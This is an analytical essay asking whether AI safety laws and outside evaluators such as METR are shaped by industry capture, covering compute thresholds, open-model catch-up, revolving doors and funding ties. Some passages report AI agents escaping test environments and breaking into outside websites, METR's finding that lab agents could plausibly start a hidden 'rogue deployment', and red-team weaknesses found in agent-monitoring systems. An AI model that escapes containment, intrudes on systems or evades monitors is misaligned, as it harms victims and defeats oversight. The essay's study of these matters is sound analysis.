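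The two accusations of capture predict different errors in who the law covers. If incumbents obtained the law to keep competitors out, the four harmless developers it covers should mostly be their competitors. If companies weakened the law, the two dangerous developers it misses should include some that lobbied about the threshold. An investigator therefore learns more from which companies the law misclassifies than from how many.

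### The case for counting computation

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention. A developer can estimate it before training begins, because it has to plan the run anyway. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 53,000 of these chips ten weeks, or longer in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute was used without seeing the model or its training data.

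The cost of a training run also rises with the number of operations it uses. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff. A threshold of 10^26 operations therefore doesn't affect most small companies and university laboratories.

The connection between computation and danger is much looser. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these links is perfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), and each step depended only on the one before, computation and risk would have a correlation of about 0.5.

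They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter. Crossing this crude threshold should trigger light duties that a regulator can later lift, such as notifying officials and testing the model. The test results should then determine which precautions the developer must take. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it studies the ecological risk in detail, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

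The second test should therefore consider a threshold together with the duty it triggers. SB 53 requires reports and documents from developers above its compute threshold, which is a suitable duty for a crude measure. A law that banned the release of any model above 10^26 operations would be far harder to defend, because it would treat a first guess about danger as an established fact. Erickson warns about an approval process based on model size, which would come close to such a ban.

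Revenue is an even cruder measure of danger. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could combine compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. Revenue roughly tracks the number of users when they pay, but not when they download a model for free. Sparing companies with little revenue, as SB 53 does, therefore means knowingly accepting some misses, because a well-funded laboratory with few customers can still have a very capable model.

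### What the count misses

The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds written into law are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the purpose of such thresholds, which is to act as a filter. They argue that a threshold can be useful for this even if it would be a poor basis for deciding which safety measures to require. They accept that compute is a very crude proxy, though, and the record since then supports Hooker's view that it can quickly become unreliable.

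Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, combines many benchmark results into a single capability score. The table lists some of these scores beside Epoch's estimates of training compute.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
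| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Grok 4 about six months later with little more than 1 percent of the computation. GPT-4 is above the European threshold but scores far below two models that are under the threshold. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI's best model of mid-2025 was below the American threshold, while a slightly weaker model was above it.

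Better algorithms explain part of this. A developer can also improve a finished model through fine-tuning and other work after the main training run. Heim and Koessler report that such work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually uses only about 1 percent of the original compute. The state laws count fine-tuning, but adding 1 percent to the total will seldom push a model over the threshold. A recent example is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the company said that the model has the same base as its predecessor and that every gain came from later training.

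A model can also improve when its user lets it reason for longer or try many times, which takes more computation per answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (2026), heavy computation at the time of use cuts the training needed for a capability from 10^26 operations to 10^24. None of the threshold rules that paper reviews attaches a duty to this kind of computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* questions, however, whether anyone could make good use of 100,000 times the normal computation on a model as weak as GPT-4. It adds that a threshold counting such computation would depend on how each customer used the model, which no developer can report in advance.

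The opposite error, covering harmless models, grows as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not rule out. It put only two above 10^26, one of them speculatively. The newest models on that list date from mid-2025, so the number is certainly higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gave median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

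These are counts of models, and a single company may account for many of them. The older and weaker models above a fixed threshold may or may not be harmless by then, depending on what they can do and how well the rest of society can defend itself.

### How quickly other developers catch up

Less capable developers match the leaders within months, at least with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A law aimed at the leaders would cover nearly all of the danger if catching up took ten years, but it covers less when the delay is this short.

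The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open models of mid-2026 performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai matched closed models that were four months older. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older, though AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them.

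Epoch AI found similar results, with open models lagging by an average of four months across general capabilities since January 2026. For hacking, its *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The real gap may be wider, since *How far behind are open models* estimates that it is almost twice what public benchmarks show. Open models may do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar tasks.

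AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 never reached the most serious level of attack in 41 tasks, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it in 20 of the 41 on average. In the simulated network attack K3 completed an average of 17 steps out of 32, against 28.5 for the American leaders. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once it has initial access. (The simulation had no active defenders.)

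How much this matters for a threshold depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of skill, every developer that reaches that level poses the same danger, even six months late. But if defenders use the best models to repair their systems first, the greatest danger comes from a model more capable than the ones they used. AISI describes the delay as preparation time for defenders, which supports heavier duties on the leading developers. This argument weakens as the delay shrinks. Illinois will require one audit a year, so an open model could match an audited one well before the next audit.

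The evidence on biology is harder to use. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models exceeded its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60 percent. Making a weapon takes much more than answering such questions, including materials and laboratory skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. It adds that anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards entirely. This evidence suggests that the risk depends partly on how a developer releases a model, which neither computation nor revenue measures.

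The companies that compute thresholds miss are thus often efficient followers, many of them Chinese developers of open models. A state attorney general might have trouble enforcing a law against a foreign laboratory even if the threshold covered it. These omissions fit badly with the theory that Anthropic and OpenAI shaped the thresholds to keep competitors out, because an incumbent with that aim would want a measure that covered cheap models nearly as capable as its own.

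Covering only the leaders may also slow the followers. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. This might explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than on general tests. If the accusation is true, a covered company's safeguards limited what an uncovered company could copy.

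### What the incidents of 2026 show

Several large developers disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times describes agents that left the closed environments meant to contain them and broke into outside websites. These incidents support duties on large developers more directly than any benchmark does, because they were real intrusions and did not depend on a criminal misusing the model. Some happened during training or testing, before a rule limited to products on sale would apply. A law that covers a company from the start of training at least applies at the right time.

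The incidents are weaker evidence that smaller developers are safe. Large developers run far more agents and have more staff and outside evaluators looking for problems. Suppose they run 100 times as many trials as all the small developers together, and every trial is equally likely to go wrong. If large developers had ten incidents, we would expect small ones to have 0.1, so a lack of reports from small developers would be almost no evidence that they are safer. The incidents may also have been caused more by careless test design than by the models' size.

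Some attacks don't involve the leading companies' models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the firm Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. The incidents at large developers are a good reason to cover those developers, but not to exempt everyone else.

### A crude threshold or a captured one

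A poor measure of danger is evidence of capture only if it was kept for some reason other than the difficulty of measuring danger. To tell the cases apart, it helps to know whether lawmakers had a better measure, who opposed that measure, and whether lawmakers revise the threshold when the evidence changes.

When lawmakers first adopted compute thresholds, the alternatives were weak. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) said that a model's capabilities were a better proxy for danger than compute, but that direct estimates of risk were still highly unreliable. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argued that compute and cost might be the only workable proxies until governments could evaluate models well. Government testers can now compare the hacking skills of finished models, so a better measure exists in that field. It cannot replace compute as the first filter, because nobody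 can test a model before training it. But for any duty that begins after training, the lack of a better measure is now a weaker excuse for relying on compute.

President Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, well before any state adopted it. Epoch estimates that the first model to exceed it was Grok-3, released in February 2025 by xAI, a younger company than Anthropic or OpenAI. It is mildly reassuring that officials could hardly have chosen the number to hit a particular rival's existing model. The history fits better with the accusation that a company asked for the threshold to avoid regulation, since such a company would want one above every existing model. Proving that a company did ask for it would require drafts or correspondence.

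The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, using a form of secondary legislation called a delegated act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the law sets no formula for doing so. The AI Act also lets officials correct individual errors. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

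California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, but that power does not clearly extend to changing who must file reports, so a new compute threshold would probably require new legislation.

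The Commission can make corrections faster than a legislature can, but companies can also ask it for favors with less public scrutiny. Comparing how often it corrects each kind of error can help detect capture. If it regularly granted exemptions to large providers but never designated a dangerous model below the threshold, that could be a sign of capture.

Whether a threshold is raised or lowered is weak evidence of the purpose of the change. Heim and Koessler give good reasons for both. Better algorithms let developers build capable models with less computation, which favors a lower threshold. A higher one makes sense if tests show that covered models are harmless, or if cheaper chips bring many small companies under the rule. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost about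 $35 million after two years and $17.5 million after four, with no change in what the model can do.

A company might favor a lower threshold to cover its rivals, or a higher one to exempt itself. One useful check is whether it would still accept its own argument if the facts changed and the argument supported a rule that hurt the company. A developer that wants the threshold lowered because small models have become dangerous should also accept stricter duties for its own small models.

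### When the companies supply the evidence

A regulator can follow the evidence and still serve the industry if the industry shaped that evidence. The political scientist Nolan McCarty examines this problem in a chapter on complexity and capacity in the Carpenter and Moss volume. Like Ball, he connects complexity with dependence on the companies' knowledge, but a regulator with more capacity of its own relies on them less.

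AI developers report their own compute figures, but not for every model, and Epoch infers many of the missing figures from benchmark scores. When Epoch checked this method against models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, GPT-5 could fall on either side of the American threshold.

Capability tests give companies even more room to report results selectively. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a second test, of turning flaws into working attacks, it came behind those two among the models that Z.ai tried. Epoch, combining several results, puts the model six to seven months behind the frontier. All of these figures can be accurate, but a company can still make its model look more or less dangerous than the full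 set suggests by choosing which results to publicize.

A developer can also have reasons to overstate or understate risk, so it isn't safe to assume that industry evidence always understates it. Investors and customers like high scores, but a regulator may respond to them by imposing heavier duties. A company might exaggerate the danger of a whole class of models to restrict its rivals, or play it down to avoid a costly rule.

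The objection does not favor replacing compute with capability benchmarks, which are a better proxy for danger but in one respect easier to manipulate. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer may be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark without making its model much less capable, but can't cut its computation so easily without losing capability. Lawmakers who worry about companies' influence on the measurements therefore have a reason to keep compute as the first filter and have someone other than the developers run the capability tests.

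AISI and CAISI already do some of that work. Their comparison of Kimi K3 with American models is better evidence than a developer's claim about itself, because they gave the models the same tasks. But they tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which requires access that developers of closed models control. A regulator that depends on cooperation may therefore know least about the least cooperative companies. It can test open models without the developer's help once the weights are public, but by then nobody can withdraw them.

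Researchers can detect a developer's influence on risk measurements when several groups have tested the same model. If the developer's results differ from independent ones about equally in both directions, the likely cause is ordinary error. If the developer's results nearly always show less risk than the independent ones and fall just below a level that triggers new duties, the developer should explain the difference. Researchers could make this comparison only if companies published results they would rather keep private, or if evaluators had the right to publish their own.

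### Which risks the rules address

Some critics object to the choice of which risks to regulate. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracts from dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in weapons that kill people, which she thinks puts Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position. If she is right, a law could track catastrophic risk perfectly and still serve the companies by drawing attention away from harms that would cost them more to prevent.

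Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, disagrees about which danger is most urgent. He still fears that AI systems are advancing faster than companies can control them, and that this could lead to engineered diseases or nuclear war. But he also distrusts the companies' warnings. He told the Associated Press that all the talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to address the danger. In his view, the public gets neither protection from catastrophe nor relief from present harms.

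*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) used keywords to search for mentions of risks in the technical documents of seven leading model families and in papers from major AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination, hate speech and false information received the most attention in the papers, and malicious uses such as hacking and weapons came third. This counts against the idea that catastrophic risk has crowded present harms out of safety research. However, keyword searches measure which risks people mentioned, not how well they dealt with them, and legislators' priorities may differ from those of researchers.

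Critics can also point to the study's finding that only ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned effects on users' thinking and mental health, such as losing skills or becoming addicted to AI assistants. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest, as their own judgment, that companies have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less, and that academic research tends to follow the industry's priorities. If they are right, research neglects harms whose remedy would reduce use, and this neglect helps every AI company, large or small. The neglect may also have an innocent cause, because such harms develop slowly and are harder to measure than an offensive answer.

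Supporters of the safety laws can reply that a law need not address every harm. Heim and Koessler argue that bias in hiring or education belongs in rules about those uses, whatever the size of the model, and that copyright and privacy rules should cover all general-purpose models. The European act combines such rules with its duties for the most capable models. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, but a state can regulate discrimination in another statute. Present and future harms are also harder to separate than the argument assumes. A break-in by an AI agent that costs its victim $10,000 is a present harm far below the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but it is evidence that a worse break-in could happen.

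The critics' best answer is that legislators have limited time, so a second statute may never pass. Legislative records could help settle this. If bills on present harms advanced about as often in sessions that passed a catastrophic-risk law as in other sessions, it would be doubtful that such laws crowd them out. The charge of capture would be much stronger if the same companies supported the catastrophic-risk law and worked to defeat the bills on present harms.

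## Job moves, funding and personal ties between companies and overseers

Many of the people able to judge the evidence that AI developers supply have worked for a developer, may work for one later, or have friends who do. The third test for capture covers these ties and the money that connects companies with their overseers. Ties are much easier to find than proof that a company changed a decision, so people who allege capture often have little other evidence.

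### How a tie can change a decision

People who worry about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, usually worry that an official will go easy on a company because she hopes it will hire her. This can happen without any offer from the company, as long as she believes that giving it trouble would hurt her chances. If it does happen, we would expect her to favor firms that might hire her over similar firms that wouldn't, and to do so before she leaves the regulator.

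The hope of a job can also make an official tougher. Law firms that defend companies against a regulator want to hire people who know its methods and have won hard cases, so an official who hopes to join one has a reason to win such cases while in office. Officials who come from industry may also be more competent, because they know where a company is likely to hide a weakness. This expertise should make their decisions stricter or more accurate, even toward firms they are connected with.

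Wei and colleagues follow James Kwak in tracing cultural capture to group identity, status and relationships. Officials may come to share the views of people who seem like themselves, people they admire, or people they meet socially. Because this doesn't require a job offer or the hope of one, it is likely to affect even officials who never change jobs. The resulting bias would probably favor an industry's whole way of seeing a problem and be greatest where the evidence leaves the most room for judgment.

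| Mechanism | What decisions should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency for a future job | Softer on likely employers than on similar firms, before the official leaves | Officials who later join industry are as strict as those who stay, or stricter |
| Expertise | Stricter or more accurate, including toward connected firms | Connected officials miss faults that their colleagues find |
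| Cultural capture | Softer on the industry in general, among stayers and leavers alike | Officials with close social ties reach the same judgments as outsiders given the same evidence |

A researcher has to separate the effect of a tie from ordinary differences between firms. Suppose a patent examiner approves 75 percent of one firm's applications and 60 percent of everyone else's, then goes to work for that firm. The 15-point gap proves little, because the firm may file better applications. But if her colleagues approve 70 percent of the firm's applications and 62 percent of the rest, the quality of the firm's applications accounts for only about 8 points. Her future job is an obvious possible explanation for the other 7, provided that the firm couldn't choose which applications she saw.

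### What studies of regulators have found

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, which friendship with one future employer would not explain. The patents also seem to have been weaker, judging by how often later patents cited them. Tabakovic and Wollmann call their results suggestive of capture.

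At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), by contrast, lawyers who later joined private firms that defend clients against the agency tended to get tougher outcomes, as the expertise account predicts. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. They also found some evidence of the opposite pattern among lawyers based in Washington.

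*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) used published résumés to trace moves between banks and their federal and state regulators. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, one would expect them to hire more regulators when enforcement was lax. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi think the pattern better fits "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire officials for their knowledge of the rules. Such hiring gives officials an incentive to favor complicated rules, rather than leniency, because complicated rules make their knowledge more valuable.

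These results conflict less than they seem to, because the jobs differ. A patent examiner makes many decisions that few outsiders look at, and each approval directly benefits the applicant. An SEC trial lawyer works on a few public cases, and the law firms that might hire her can see how well she fights. The bank study measured flows of people rather than individual decisions, so it could miss favors to particular banks. The SEC result may also have an innocent explanation, which is that private firms hire the best lawyers, who would have won tough settlements whatever their career plans.

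Some work in AI oversight resembles the trial lawyer's. An evaluator who finds and publishes a serious flaw in a well-known model gains a reputation that other employers can see. Unpublished decisions, such as which weaknesses to leave out of a report or which incidents are too minor to pursue, are more like the patent examiner's work, and leniency is therefore more likely in them. An investigator who reads only published reports will tend to see the work where ties do the least harm.

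### Job moves and investments in AI policy

The government institutes that test AI models have hired people from AI companies almost from the start. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US institute, now called CAISI, in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. The institutes would have had difficulty finding many people with the same skills elsewhere.

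Others have moved from government to companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, as did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK institute as prime minister, took advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic the same year and said he would give the pay to charity.

Kelly's move to Anthropic shows that a job change alone is weak evidence of capture. Her institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time in August 2024, and within months it published an evaluation of a model from each. If she had traded leniency for a job, the institute should have treated Anthropic more gently than OpenAI, and nobody has shown that it did. The institute also could not penalize either company, so it had few favors to offer.

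Two examples in Wei and colleagues' interviews involve legislation. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of technology companies, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. His position changed along with his interests, but he was a lobbyist by then, so the case illustrates what a company can gain by recruiting an insider and does not show that he was lenient in office. In the second example, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. That is some evidence of better access, but it does not show that Microsoft changed any legislation.

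The experts disagreed about how serious the revolving door was in early 2024. Some thought it a minor issue, while others expected it to grow once rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts either had ties to the industry or hoped to work for it later. On cultural capture, Wei and colleagues found concern about status in seven interviews, including officials' wish to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But no interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes in finance.

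Outside money can also pay for government staff. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that some government roles exist only if a third party funds them, and a former congressional aide thought that more technical staff made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Funders who favor stricter rules also pay for staff. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic AI risk, was funding AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit. Critics of either group can cite such funding to allege capture, but they need the same further evidence in both cases.

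Officials who oppose AI regulation also have ties to the industry. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, before he became President Trump's science adviser. David Sacks, who calls Anthropic's proposals a bid for regulatory capture, came to the White House from Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that his financial disclosures showed 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest. The White House had given him ethics waivers, which allow an official to work on matters that affect his investments if the government judges the interest too small to influence him.

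A portfolio like that would probably gain from light regulation, so it gives Sacks a motive to oppose AI safety laws. But many people without such investments oppose these laws for the same reasons he gives, so his opposition alone doesn't show whether he is acting from belief or financial interest. Decisions in which his beliefs and interests conflict would be a better test. The charge that he acts from interest would be weaker if he had supported a deregulatory measure that hurt companies in his portfolio, and much stronger if he had made exceptions to his usual views where those companies stood to gain.

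### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

METR is a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei named it as an example of an outside evaluator that could work inside AI companies with employee-level access. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The charge combines claims about money, personal ties and control, and some are much better supported than others.

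METR reports that it depends on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model use for its tests. It also cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This rule was once looser. In an undated post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder Beth Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The change matters more now that Anthropic's stock market listing has made many of its employees rich.

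The critics have focused mainly on shared donors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* states that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. It adds that the foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. METR's list of supporters does not include Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, the foundation's current name. But the list doesn't settle whether the foundation funds METR, because it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which may pass on money from donors it doesn't name.

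A less direct alleged tie involves Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund foundations that support METR. Protos did not verify the claim. It cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife had moved a stake of up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic to a nonprofit, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's valuation in May. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving said that the shares did not go to his organization. None of this shows that proceeds from the shares reached METR.

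Two other connections are easier to check, and critics rarely mention one of them. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, in May 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part, according to the company's announcement. (Moskovitz was also only a participant, though Erickson's column for Townhall credits him with leading the round.) METR's own list includes Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Schmidt and his wife, and money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's giving. So people who invested in Anthropic have supported METR. The list gives no amounts, though, and METR would have more reason to fear losing a large donor than a small one.

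In August, METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos doubles this to an annual rate of $142 million, but one good half-year doesn't show that METR will keep raising money at that rate. Having many donors gives each one less power over METR, but it doesn't limit the influence of an outlook that many of them share. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reports that several of the main donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into research on AI risk.

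Infobae also reports that METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Barnes worked at the last two. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano led. In 2023, while the team was still part of his center, Anthropic named him a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. He left the trust in 2024 when he joined the US institute. Ajeya Cotra, now on METR's technical staff, previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

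METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some lab employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and argues that METR's staff would fail such a standard. The standard is a fair one for choosing reviewers, but it doesn't show whether any particular reviewer had such a relationship or whether it changed what she wrote.

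These ties fit the conditions for cultural capture better than those for a trade of favors. METR's staff and many Anthropic employees share a profession, a workplace and a belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But that belief partly conflicts with AI companies' commercial interests, so the direction of any bias is uncertain. A reviewer might trust colleagues too readily because they seem to take the danger seriously, or judge their safety claims more harshly than an outsider would because she thinks more is at stake.

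Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and without access METR can't do most of this work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that should not count as audits. METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

The terms improved only gradually. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic could redact sensitive passages or veto the whole review. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic made no redactions and let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way. This gave some protection against a hidden veto, because readers would have noticed if no review appeared.

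Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR has employee-like access and will publish its results. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic has given up its right to block publication. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. So far, only METR has these terms. Other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

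The new arrangement reduces the risk of suppressed findings and may increase the risk of cultural capture. Six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops and office space, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Amodei and Anthropic compare this with bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found a culture in which its staff deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up.

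### What METR's findings show

If the ties have compromised METR, its judgments of Anthropic should be softer than the evidence warrants. The February report is a useful test because METR published its reasoning in detail. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's formal tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

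METR found serious weaknesses in the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers everything from no chance to nearly even odds. The survey's title and wording may have biased people toward saying that the model was less capable. Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer that implied more risk. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. This was an error, because one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) listed it as a significant issue in its original review.

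METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests and the lack of credible cases of the model automating a dangerous field of research after months of public use. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. In its updated review, which assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey error, METR rated the reasoning behind three of the five main claims as having significant issues. It agreed with four of the claims and was uncertain about one.

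The evidence here leans against capture. METR reported the miscounted answer, which a reviewer who wanted to protect Anthropic could have omitted, and it published the original review alongside the updated one, so anyone can see what the company had to correct. METR also accepted Anthropic's conclusion despite finding the argument inadequate, which could be read as leniency. One review of a claim that was probably true is a weak test of capture. Having to report, just before a launch, that a model was too dangerous to release would be a much harder test.

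METR has also published unwelcome findings about several companies. Its first Frontier Risk Report, summarized in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), concluded that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Comparing how an overseer treats different companies is a more informative way to judge whether a tie to one of them matters. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, according to METR's list of publications, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses. METR thus found flaws at both companies, but counting them would not show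 whether it was equally strict, because the systems differ and an extra person worked on OpenAI's.

Comparing METR's ratings with those of other evaluators could help show whether a tie between METR and Anthropic affects METR's judgment. Suppose METR marked 30 percent of Anthropic's safety claims and 50 percent of OpenAI's as poorly supported. This could mean that METR favors Anthropic or that Anthropic argues more carefully. If evaluators with no connection to either company reviewed the same claims and marked 45 percent of Anthropic's and 50 percent of OpenAI's, more careful argument would explain only 5 points of METR's 20-point gap. If METR's gap stayed larger than theirs over time, that would be evidence that the tie affects its judgment. An investigator would still need proof of intent and of a shift in policy to call it capture.

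The shared donors, friendships and past jobs are good evidence of an opportunity for capture, and in a few cases of a motive. They don't support the claim by Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, that Anthropic and its associates directly control the institutions that would audit AI companies. But METR is less independent than a public regulator should want, mainly because Anthropic invited it and can end the arrangement.

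### The Accenture contract

Anthropic has closer ties to its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired Accenture as an evaluator, "paying it $1 billion over five years", but neither company's announcement describes a fee of that size. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture describes the purpose more broadly, as investment in AI safety. Part of Anthropic's billion may well go to Accenture, but the announcements don't give an amount, and Accenture's own billion is not a payment from Anthropic.

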